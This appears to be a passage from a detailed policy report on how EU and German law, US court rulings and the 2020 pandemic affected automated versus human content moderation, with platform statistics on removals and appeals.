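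When a host removes a post after a police referral, it applies its own terms, but the police could follow up with a removal order. Several experts told FRA that the threat of an order makes hosts more willing to comply, and some authorities consider this the purpose of the regulation. But German police wait two working days before checking whether referred terrorist content is gone. That leaves enough time for a person to review the content, so referrals encourage hosts to remove more but give them little reason to automate.

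### Did the regulation cause over-removal or automation?

FRA interviewed 62 experts from authorities, hosting companies, civil society and universities, but doesn't claim they are representative. Interviewees in all these groups saw a risk that hosts would remove legitimate content, because hosts must act before they can contest an order. Some also feared that hosts would moderate too strictly to avoid having to adopt specific measures. This is good evidence that people who work with the regulation recognise the incentive to remove too much, but the interviews can't show how many legitimate posts hosts removed because of it.

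The official Dutch evaluation, which Ecorys carried out for the justice ministry's research centre, is more favourable. It drew on documents, workshops, 28 interviews and case studies of three other countries, and found no sign of systematic over-removal. The Dutch authority issues no order for about three quarters of the content it flags, because the content either isn't clearly terrorist or has already disappeared.

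An important weakness of the evaluation, which WODC acknowledges, is that nobody had objected to or appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had tested the authority's judgement. In Germany, hosts or users objected to six orders in 2025, and the police withdrew all six. Those six were 2% of the year's orders, but nobody knows how many of the uncontested orders were also mistaken.

The Dutch result also covers only what the authority ordered and leaves out content that platforms removed to avoid orders. The Netherlands sends no referrals for terrorist content and had not required any host to adopt specific measures, so its experience offers little evidence about the parts of the regulation most likely to encourage early removal.

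Germany has used those parts. In 2025 its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, was pursuing two hosts that it considered exposed to terrorist content. The regulator lists measures that these and other hosts took, including keyword lists, hash matching, self-learning filters and AI checks of images. Hosts also had people verify content that software rated high-risk. Specific measures led to 10,562 removals in 2025, followed by 42 complaints and seven reinstatements.

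These 10,562 removals are the clearest case of the regulation leading to more filtering, although the regulator doesn't separately count those that software decided alone. Even if software had decided all of them, they would be a negligible part of the hundreds of millions of automated actions on the largest platforms. The small number of complaints doesn't show that mistakes were rare, because people may be reluctant to contest a removal that labels their post as terrorist.

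Some of FRA's interviewees thought the emphasis on speed had encouraged automation more widely. They also said companies had laid off or outsourced moderators for economic reasons. Interviews can't separate the two causes, because a company that wants to save money on reviewers also benefits from having a legal reason to use software.

### What platforms did with complaints under NetzDG

NetzDG was a better test of the queue argument because its deadlines ran from when users complained. In the first half of 2018, the first six months in which the act fully applied, YouTube reported receiving complaints about roughly 215,000 items and removing 27% of them. Twitter removed 11% of about 265,000. Facebook, which had a separate and less accessible complaint form, received complaints about only 1,704 items and removed 362 (21%).

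All three platforms rejected most complaints, so the threat of fines didn't lead them to remove everything that users reported. But the removal rates don't show whether the removed posts were unlawful, how many lawful posts the platforms removed before anyone complained, or how often software made the decision.

When someone reported a post under German law, Facebook checked it against its own worldwide rules first and considered German law only if the post passed. A post that broke both was therefore removed under Facebook's rules. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because the figures in its 2018 report left out many complaints made through Facebook's ordinary reporting system.

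### Legal notices account for very few decisions

The strongest evidence against deadlines being a main cause of automation is that platforms rarely act on legal notices. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Social media platforms show the same pattern, although shopping services dominate the DSA database and could account for much of the overall figure.

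In the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 95,993 actions that began with a user's legal notice and 258.7 million that it took on its own initiative. If software had decided all the notice-driven actions and people had decided the rest, TikTok's automated share would have been 0.04%. The table shows the same comparison for all eight platforms, based on figures Trujillo and colleagues took from the platforms' reports.

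| Platform | Actions after legal notices | Own-initiative actions for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| X | 388,095 | 54 |
| YouTube, including adverts | 418,761 | 190 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 630 |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 1,100 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 2,700 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 6,700 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 8,300 |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 135,000 |

Together the eight platforms reported about 1.15 million actions after legal notices and 794 million on their own initiative. Notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose reports get priority under the DSA, led to about 3,500 more. Snapchat's figures are uncertain because in the DSA database the company attributed 1.76 million actions to legal notices, nearly 600 times as many as in its own report. For the other platforms, no plausible correction would make actions after legal notices a large share of the total.

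Platforms can also process small numbers of notices quickly without automating their other decisions. In a European monitoring exercise on hate speech, TikTok received 362 notices and reviewed about nine in ten within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published TikTok's assessment under Code of Conduct*. The results don't show whether people or software reviewed the notices, but a few people could have reviewed that many.

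### How the law can affect a platform's "own" decisions

The 99% figure describes the rule a platform cited, not why it had the rule or let software enforce it. Almost every large platform's terms ban terrorist propaganda, as does the law. If a platform builds a filter because it fears removal orders, each post the filter catches still counts as an own-initiative action under the platform's terms. The better the filter works, the fewer orders there are, so a law could transform moderation with little visible effect on the figures for orders and notices.

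Actions that platforms report as enforcement of their own terms probably include illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest told regulators they file content under their own rules when it breaks both those rules and the law. TikTok and Snapchat base all their own-initiative actions on their terms. Only Snapchat systematically used the database field for marking such content as also illegal, and it did so in 28.9% of cases. Snapchat files only a small part of its actions, so that percentage isn't a good estimate for the industry, but it shows that actions reported under a platform's terms can include a great deal of illegal content.

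Experts with moderation experience told FRA that major hosts stepped up their efforts when the European Commission proposed the terrorist content regulation in 2018, apparently hoping to make the law unnecessary. If so, part of the law's effect came years before the first removal order.

This reply shows that the law's effect could be larger than the notice figures suggest, but not that it is large. A deadline for terrorist content or intimate images gives a company little reason to automate the removal of spam or out-of-scope shopping listings, which make up much of what software removes. The share of TikTok's video removals that were automated doubled worldwide in the year up to spring 2022, and almost all of that increase came before the EU's one-hour rule applied. TikTok may have been preparing for the rule, but growth and cost explain a worldwide change more simply.

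### What comparison would separate the causes?

Comparing EU countries by their number of removal orders is a poor test of whether deadlines drive automation. An order from any member state applies throughout the EU, and Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99% of their moderation decisions uniformly across the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area. Germany had 245 orders in 2025 and Ireland had one, but a platform that automated because of the German orders would have changed its moderation in Ireland too.

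A better test would compare types of content on the same platform, before and after a deadline takes effect. The Take It Down Act suits this test because it covers intimate images published without consent but not other nudity that platforms ban. Suppose software decided 60% of removals in both categories before the act, and 80% for intimate images and 75% for other nudity afterwards. If the two shares would otherwise have risen equally, the deadline accounts for five points of the 20-point rise for intimate images, and causes common to both categories account for the other 15.

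Platforms had a year to prepare between the act's passage in May 2025 and the start of their duties, so a comparison that began in early 2026 could miss most of the effect. For the terrorist content regulation, the baseline would have to come from before the 2018 proposal, so the DSA database, which opened only in 2023, cannot provide it.

Comparing Germany with German-speaking Switzerland, which shares the language but never had NetzDG, could help show whether the law increased automation. If automation of hate speech removals rose faster for posts from Germany than for similar posts from Switzerland around 2018, the law would be a likely cause. Its repeal in 2024 is a less useful test, because a platform that has already paid for a classifier has little reason to switch it off when the deadline disappears. Automation could therefore stay high even if the law had caused it.

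Platforms hold the records needed for these tests, but their public reports don't break down automated removals by country, content type and week over a long enough period. The European Commission could request those records for its evaluation of the terrorist content regulation. In February 2026 it announced that it would conclude the evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*.

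## Where does the law still require a person?

EU law generally lets a platform's software find, judge and remove a post without human review. It requires human involvement mainly when the user complains, so a user who never complains usually has no right to have a person look at the post.

The main rule is Article 20(6) of the DSA, which requires platforms to decide internal complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must explain its decision and tell them about independent, certified out-of-court dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

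The EU's Copyright Directive is stricter than Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act when users complain about removals for copyright infringement. It requires "human review" of those removals, a phrase Article 20(6) doesn't use.

### What counts as supervision?

On the hypothetical platform from the opening section, people decided 40 of 50 appeals and software decided the other 10. Whether the DSA allows this depends on whether Article 20(6) applies to each complaint or to the complaint system as a whole.

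The ban on purely automated decisions suggests that a person must help decide each complaint, in which case the ten appeals break the rule. The word "supervision" suggests a looser requirement, since a supervisor doesn't normally redo every piece of work. The Copyright Directive also supports the looser reading, because it shows that EU legislators could explicitly require human review when they wanted it.

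The choice matters because the largest platforms handle so many complaints. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos worldwide in a single quarter. Suppose a platform decides four million complaints in half a year, and each employee reviews for six hours a day on 110 working days, or about 40,000 minutes in total. With 100 full-time employees, each complaint gets about one minute, and with 500 it gets about five. If the platform had as many EU moderators as TikTok (3,738) and they spent a tenth of their time on complaints, each complaint would get just under four minutes.

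| How the platform handles four million complaints | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|
| A person studies each one for five minutes | 500 |
| A person takes 30 seconds to confirm or reject the software's proposal | 50 |
| Software decides, and people audit 1% for five minutes each | 5 |

The third arrangement is hard to reconcile with Article 20(6), because the auditors supervise the system but software alone decides the 99% of complaints they don't sample. The second is harder to rule out because a person takes part in every decision, although someone with 30 seconds per case may approve whatever the software proposes. No ruling by the EU's Court of Justice appears to settle how much attention that person must give each complaint.

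The European Commission has shown that it will calculate review times. When it fined X €120 million in December 2025, it objected in part to the blue checkmarks that X sells to "verified" accounts. According to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026), the Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, which it considered too short to verify anyone's identity. The 100 employees in the example would have about as long for each complaint. The comparison is loose, though, because the checkmark decision concerned deceptive design, and complaints vary much more than identity checks. A reviewer can reject a spammer's appeal in seconds but may need far longer for a satirical video.

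A reviewer who can't read the language of a post is also hardly "appropriately qualified" to judge a complaint about it, no matter how much time they have.

### The duty to disclose automation

Several DSA articles require platforms to reveal when they use software, without limiting how much they use it:

- Article 14 covers the terms and conditions, which must describe both algorithmic decision-making and human review, as a summary by the European Parliament explains.
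- Article 15 covers transparency reports. Platforms must describe their automated moderation, estimate its accuracy and error rate, and list any safeguards. They must also give the number of complaints, the outcomes and the median time to a decision.
- Article 16 covers people who report illegal content. The platform must tell them if it used automated means to handle their notice.
- Article 17, as described earlier, requires the same disclosure in the statement of reasons.
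- Article 42 adds duties for very large platforms, which must report their moderation staff by official EU language, along with those employees' qualifications and training.

These figures aren't enough to check compliance with Article 20(6). Article 42 doesn't require platforms to report separately how many people handle complaints, so dividing complaints by the total number of moderators doesn't show each complaint handler's workload. The median time doesn't help either, because it includes waiting. A complaint that waits two days and then gets a ten-second review counts as taking two days.

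Article 17 has the most practical value for users, who can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a formal complaint that Facebook often fails to make clear why it suspended an account or removed a post, leaving users with little to argue with when they appeal (*April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, 2025). These are one party's allegations, but they show how a thin explanation can weaken the review of an appeal even if a qualified person carries it out.

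Article 12 of the DSA comes closer to giving users a right to reach a person. Users must be able to contact a platform by a means that does "not solely rely on automated tools", according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. A chatbot alone is therefore not enough, but the person who answers needn't have any power over the removal of content.

### Does any rule apply to the first decision?

The EU's terrorist content regulation comes closest to requiring a person to be involved around the time of the first decision. When a host uses technical tools as part of its "specific measures" against terrorist content, it must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, so that the tools don't remove legitimate material. But the regulation doesn't require the check to come before the removal, and the safeguard applies only to hosts that must adopt such measures.

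Under the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform must usually give a news organisation its reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before acting against it for breaking the platform's terms. The act doesn't require a person to read the reply, but the wait prevents the instant removals that make software much more convenient than a human reviewer.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule against solely automated decisions, could have a much wider effect. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Whether it covers ordinary moderation depends on three disputed points.

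**How much human involvement is enough?** In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people's creditworthiness with software. The court held that calculating a score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. By the same logic, a removal could count as automated even if a reviewer clicked to confirm it, if reviewers nearly always followed the software. Labelling the decision "Partially automated" wouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

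**Is a removal significant enough?** Users have a contract with the platform, so every action under its terms arguably has a legal effect. But under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a "similarly significant" effect must be more than trivial, and deleting a spam comment seems unlikely to qualify. Losing an account that provides someone's income is a much stronger case. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of a user's account, partly because he used it for his work.

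The GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions have an exception for decisions authorised by another EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The DSA is arguably such a law, since it was clearly written with automated moderation in mind and gives users explanations and appeals. But it never expressly authorises purely automated decisions, and it leaves the GDPR's rules in force. The test is also stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the religious or political views that many posts reveal. Platforms could instead argue that automation is necessary for their contract with the user, but they would then have to offer human intervention after the decision if the user asked for it.

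A person would have to make the first decision only if Article 22 covered the removal and no exception applied. TikTok reported about 220 million solely automated actions in the EU over half a year in late 2025, and all of them could then need human involvement. That would take about 2,750 full-time reviewers at 30 seconds per action, or 27,500 at five minutes. TikTok already has 3,738 moderators and could manage the lower number, but 30 seconds may not amount to real human involvement under the SCHUFA ruling. Courts seem more likely to accept the DSA as sufficient authorisation for most removals and to reserve Article 22 for serious cases such as account bans.

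### What regulators have enforced

Regulators have so far focused on whether users can complain effectively, not on who decides the complaint. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge its decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the finding, users couldn't explain why they disagreed or submit evidence. Meta denied breaking the law.

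The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It will also let users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 previously needed.

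The text box could considerably improve the second look. Without it, a reviewer sees only the post that the software assessed and has to guess whether a violent image, for example, is part of a news report. But explanations take time to read. If a quarter of the four million complainants in the earlier example send material that takes four minutes to study, the platform needs another 100 full-time employees. A language model could summarise the material, but the reviewer would then also depend on software to understand the complaint.

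The case against X has moved more slowly. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), opened an investigation on 12 November 2025 into whether X lets users appeal when it refuses to remove content they have reported. It is also examining whether X tells people the outcome of their reports and has an easy-to-use complaint system. The regulator named paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 20 as those X was most likely to have broken, but did not name the paragraph on qualified staff.

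Elon Musk and X Holdings, X's parent company, went to court the following month and obtained a stay. They argued that the regulator first had to establish that they were providers of X in the EU alongside its Irish company, according to The Journal's *Elon Musk and X lose High Court bid*. Ireland's High Court rejected the challenge and lifted the stay on 18 November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). The dispute over whom the regulator could investigate had taken most of a year, and the court made no finding about the complaint system.

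Complaint handling is also a small part of the Irish regulator's work. Carolan (2026) reports in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* that the regulator had five investigations of large platforms under way in May 2026, four of which concerned reporting tools at TikTok and LinkedIn and the choice of recommendation feeds on Facebook and Instagram. None of these cases tests how many complaints a platform may leave almost entirely to software.

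### When police need a warrant to open a file

In the United States, whether an employee looked at a file can affect a criminal case. American platforms that become aware of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. But if a private company has already searched a file, police can repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they don't go further than the company did.

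In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening email attachments that Google had reported but no one at Google had opened. Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's attachments to images that Google employees had previously identified as child abuse material. The investigator opened the attachments without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court found that by opening them, he had gone further than Google.

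Federal appeals courts are divided on whether police need a warrant to open files matched by hash. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open them without one. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant, but still admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

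The disagreement between the Ninth and Sixth Circuits resembles the earlier question of how to count a thousand removals based on one reviewer's judgement. The Ninth Circuit held that an employee's earlier viewing of a matching image did not count as viewing Wilson's file. The Sixth Circuit considered a hash match so reliable that police would learn almost nothing new by opening the file. That reasoning is much weaker when a classifier flags an image nobody has seen before. If platforms find more of this material with classifiers, police may need warrants more often, even where courts accept hash matches.

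These rulings don't require a platform to have a person view a file. The platform can remove and report it automatically, and police can then apply for a warrant, but that takes time, which may matter if a child is in danger. Having an employee view the file first avoids the delay but exposes the employee to the material.

No public national figure seems to exist for how many reported files a person viewed before the company reported them. NCMEC's reporting form has a field for whether the company viewed the entire file, so the records for an estimate should exist, although companies can leave the field blank. A platform's automated share of child abuse removals can't be used instead, because an employee may view a file after software removes it but before the company reports it.

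## What happened when reviewers were sent home in 2020?

In March 2020 Facebook and YouTube sent content reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic and relied more on software. Because the pandemic forced this change, those months are a natural experiment in reducing human review, though a messy one. When a platform instead cuts human review because its software has improved, it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

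Many reviewers couldn't continue their work at home. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* says platforms cited privacy and legal reasons. Facebook also said that some material was too graphic to review with family around (*Press Call Transcript*, 2020).

Platforms have since replaced much of the moderation software they used in 2020, in Meta's case partly with language models, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to today's systems.

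### YouTube removed more videos and reversed more removals

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube was unusually open about its decision to let software remove many videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

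| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated on appeal | Reversal rate | Reinstatements as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9m | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1m | 165,941 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4m | 325,439 | 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |

These figures come from Google, mostly through news reports. O'Donovan (2020), then Google UK's head of government affairs, confirmed the 11.4 million in a letter to a British public standards committee. The appeal counts for 2020 come from BBC News' *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. The reinstatement figures come from the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

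The 2019 row, from the online video news site Tubefilter, may not be fully comparable with the others. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company changed how it counted appeals in June 2020 and corrected the reinstatement figures for late 2019.

YouTube removed 1.9 times as many videos in the second quarter as in the first, slightly less than the "more than double" it claimed. Reinstatements rose faster, by a factor of 3.9. Users appealed almost the same share of removals as before (2.9%, up from 2.7%), so the rise in reinstatements came mostly from the increase in removals and from each appeal being twice as likely to succeed.

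One would expect this higher reversal rate if fewer people checked videos before removal. YouTube normally sent videos flagged by software to reviewers, so on appeal a second person reviewed the first one's decision. In spring 2020, often no one at the company had watched the video before the appeal.

The 161,000 reinstatements probably cover only some of the mistakes. YouTube said that in a normal quarter its reviewers cleared millions of videos that software had flagged. Without those reviewers, the software could have wrongly removed many such videos, but YouTube never published how many it did remove. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020) quoted the Financial Times as writing that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, but the quoted passage gave no number.

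TheWrap reported that extremism removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, while child safety removals only doubled. The extremism figures fit YouTube's statement that removals in its two most sensitive areas had more than tripled, but the child safety figure doesn't. YouTube may have meant a narrower group of videos, such as dangerous dares.

YouTube also reduced the harm its mistakes did to users. A channel normally lost its account after three strikes in 90 days. During the pandemic, YouTube stopped giving strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. People still corrected some of the software's decisions, but only after YouTube had removed the video and its owner had appealed.

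### Facebook and Instagram acted less where they depended on people

Facebook, as Meta was then called, reported large increases in some figures and large decreases in others. The table's figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), written by the company's vice president of integrity at the time.

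| Platform and type of content | Actions, Jan–Mar 2020 | Actions, Apr–Jun 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: hate speech | 0.81m | 3.3m | +308% |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6m | 22.5m | +134% |
| Facebook: terrorism | 6.3m | 8.7m | +38% |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6m | 9.5m | +10% |
| Facebook: organised hate | 4.7m | 4.0m | −15% |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4m | 15.1m | −41% |
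| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7m | 0.91m | −46% |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0m | 0.48m | −52% |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3m | 0.28m | −79% |

Rosen attributed the drop in actions against suicide and self-injury content on both platforms, and against child exploitation content on Instagram, to the shortage of reviewers. Reviewers judged this material themselves, and software normally applied their decisions to matching copies, so one missed review could leave many copies up. The drop in actions therefore can't be used to estimate how much review work stopped.

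Facebook didn't publish that figure either. When a reporter asked whether human review had fallen by half or by two-thirds, Rosen said the company had no exact numbers. By August most reviewers were working online again, but they couldn't do all of their usual work from home.

The type of content doesn't fully explain the pattern. Child exploitation removals halved on Instagram but rose by a tenth on Facebook. Perhaps Facebook had more known images to match against, but the company didn't explain the difference.

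Gizmodo found that appeals fell to near zero in every category on Facebook. The company told users that they could say they disagreed with a decision, but that it "likely won't review content a second time". Counting successful appeals would therefore have suggested that Facebook made almost no mistakes.

Facebook nevertheless restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 under its organised hate rules, all without an appeal. The first number equals 6% of the quarter's terrorism actions, although some of those posts may have been removed before the quarter began. Rosen told reporters that staff had examined users' disagreements in aggregate to find problems. That method can expose an error that software has repeated thousands of times, such as one caused by a harmless image in a matching bank, but it is much less likely to help someone whose post was misread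 in an isolated error.

### The same shortage can raise or lower removals

The invented platform from the opening section shows how losing reviewers can either raise or lower the number of removals. Its classifier flags 1,000 posts a day, of which 772 break the rules, and reviewers normally judge the 600 that software doesn't remove. Suppose most reviewers go home, and those who remain can judge only 100 posts a day, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

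| Response | Total removals | Wrongful removals | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal staffing, threshold 0.95 | 780 | 8 | 0 |
| Fewer reviewers, threshold still 0.95 | 490 | 8 | 290 |
| Fewer reviewers, threshold cut to 0.80 | 830 | 88 | 30 |
| Threshold cut to 0.50, reviewers handle only appeals | 1,000 | 228 | 0 |

The last column leaves out posts that score below 0.50. If the platform keeps its threshold, removals fall by 37% and users see more harmful posts. If it lowers the threshold to 0.50, removals rise by 28%, but more than a fifth of them are mistakes.

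YouTube's account matches the last two rows. Instagram's figures for suicide and self-injury look more like the second. A platform might reasonably avoid lowering the threshold for such content, because software could confuse a post that encourages self-harm with one about recovering from it.

The large rise in hate speech removals fits this pattern less clearly. Rosen attributed it to wider use of automation in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Extending a classifier to another language raises removals even if its threshold doesn't change, and Facebook didn't disclose whether it had changed any thresholds.

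### How much of the change came from losing reviewers?

YouTube's removals nearly doubled from an unusually low base. The 6.1 million removals in the first quarter of 2020 were about two million below normal, according to the marketing information company WARC, and that quarter included the first weeks of reduced review in March. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* reported 8,988,500 removals in the second quarter of 2019, so removals rose only 27% over a year.

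YouTube users also submitted more flags, with 12.2 million in the first quarter and over 15.5 million in the second, an increase of about 28%. The increase could reflect more uploads, more viewing or more harmful videos. Channel removals, more than 90% of them for spam, scams or misleading content, stayed close to two million, so there was no sign of a general surge in spam accounts. Even if the number of rule-breaking videos had grown as fast as user flags, that growth would explain less than a third of the increase in video removals between the two quarters.

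Facebook changed its moderation in several other ways at the same time. It sped up a reorganisation already under way, in which software ranked posts for review and made more of the initial decisions. It also removed over seven million pieces of harmful misinformation about the virus, a subject that had hardly existed at the start of the year. Hate speech removals would probably have risen even if every reviewer had stayed in the office, because the company had also expanded its automation in the first quarter.

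Suicide and self-injury removals on Facebook had also begun to fall earlier. They dropped from 5.0 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and that quarter was mostly over when the reviewers left. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists a later revision to Facebook's figures for this category, which is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the fall.

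Because many of YouTube's removals no longer brought a strike, users with weak cases had less reason to appeal. That alone could raise the reversal rate. Users also had 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so each quarter's appeals include some from the previous quarter's removals.

If the 49% reversal rate on appeals applied to every removal, YouTube would have wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos in the second quarter. That is almost certainly too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and many spammers don't bother. Having people review a random sample of removals from before and after March would have avoided this bias, but neither company published such a sample for the videos or posts it removed.

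In 2021 YouTube introduced the violative view rate, which estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Reviewers judge a sample of views, and the company included figures for earlier quarters, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. *YouTube discloses prevalence of rulebreaking videos for first time* reported that the rate held steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020.

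So viewers apparently saw about as much rule-breaking material as before. The extra removals may have made up for the lost reviews, or they may have made little difference to viewers. More than three quarters of the removed videos had fewer than ten views, and 42% had none. The rate doesn't measure how many harmless videos YouTube took down.

Even this kind of evidence is missing for some content on Facebook. The company couldn't estimate how often users saw violent and graphic content or adult nudity in the second quarter, because it had put removing harmful posts ahead of measuring them. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gave only an upper limit for suicide and self-injury content, 0.05% of views. A fourfold rise in exposure, from 0.01% to 0.04%, would have stayed below that limit.

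### The reviewers return

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter (2020). His statement is good evidence about the software of the time, because YouTube had little to gain from exaggerating the software's faults.

Instagram's figures are the clearest test of what reviewers contributed, because they cover both the reduction and the recovery. Actions against suicide and self-injury content rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and those against child nudity and sexual exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Both returned to roughly their early 2020 levels. Before the pandemic, both had been well above their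 second-quarter lows, so the drop didn't continue an earlier decline, whereas on Facebook it did.

Rosen's explanation is much more likely than a real collapse in harmful posts followed by a full recovery three months later. In 2020, Instagram's software could not keep up enforcement in these two categories without the company's usual reviewers. The number of people who saw the posts it missed is unknown.

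A month into the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the new automation must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, the group's York and McSherry (2026) conceded in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the automation would not be temporary.

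## What do successful appeals reveal about decisions no one reviewed?

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them. The platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. In many of those cases no person had looked at the content before the user complained, so appeals are one of the few sources of evidence on what software gets wrong. But the Commission's total doesn't show how many of the reversed decisions were made by software and how many by people, and it covers only decisions that users appealed.

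### Four in ten complaints succeeded

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. Very large platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the original decisions, or 39.1%, though the rate varies widely between services.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4m | 46.2% |
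| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3m | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0m | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3m | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5m | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4m | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1m | 11.8% |

These services account for about 90% of the complaints. The calculation excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. The overall rate would be 28% if Google Search rejected all of them and 56% if it accepted them all.

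The difference between the Commission's 30% and Maynard's 39% is weak evidence that moderation got worse. The Commission published its total before the reports for the second half of 2025 were due, so the two figures probably cover mostly different periods. Platforms also had more freedom in how they counted complaints before the common template.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. A merchant might correct a price or supply a missing safety certificate, and the shopping service would restore a listing it had been right to take down. That could explain part of the 90% at Google Shopping and SHEIN.

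YouTube's low reversal rate is also ambiguous. Platforms may temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep filing plainly baseless ones, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions that Maynard counted. The low rate could mean that YouTube receives an unusually large number of baseless complaints. But YouTube decides which complaints are baseless, so an overly strict complaints team would also produce both a low reversal rate and many suspensions.

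### From a reversal rate to an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. It is a poor measure of error because it depends so much on who complains.

If users appeal a share *a* of a platform's decisions, and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, then the platform reverses *a* × *r* of all its decisions after a complaint. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the platform's error rate is at least *a* × *r*. The table applies this calculation to the second half of 2025, using figures for own-initiative actions that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the platforms' reports.

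| Platform | Actions | Appealed (*a*) | Reversed on appeal (*r*) | Known errors (*a* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7m | 6.0% | 46.2% | 2.8% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7m | 6.7% | 36% | 2.4% |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0m | 23% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Snapchat | 19.8m | 0.7% | 11.8% | 0.1% |

TikTok's reversal rate is almost five times YouTube's, but the two platforms corrected a similar share of their decisions because YouTube's users appealed about four times as often. YouTube's share would be only 0.9% if its complaints also covered its 48 million actions on adverts. Snapchat's share is tiny mainly because hardly anyone appealed, which could mean that Snapchat makes few mistakes or that its users don't contest them.

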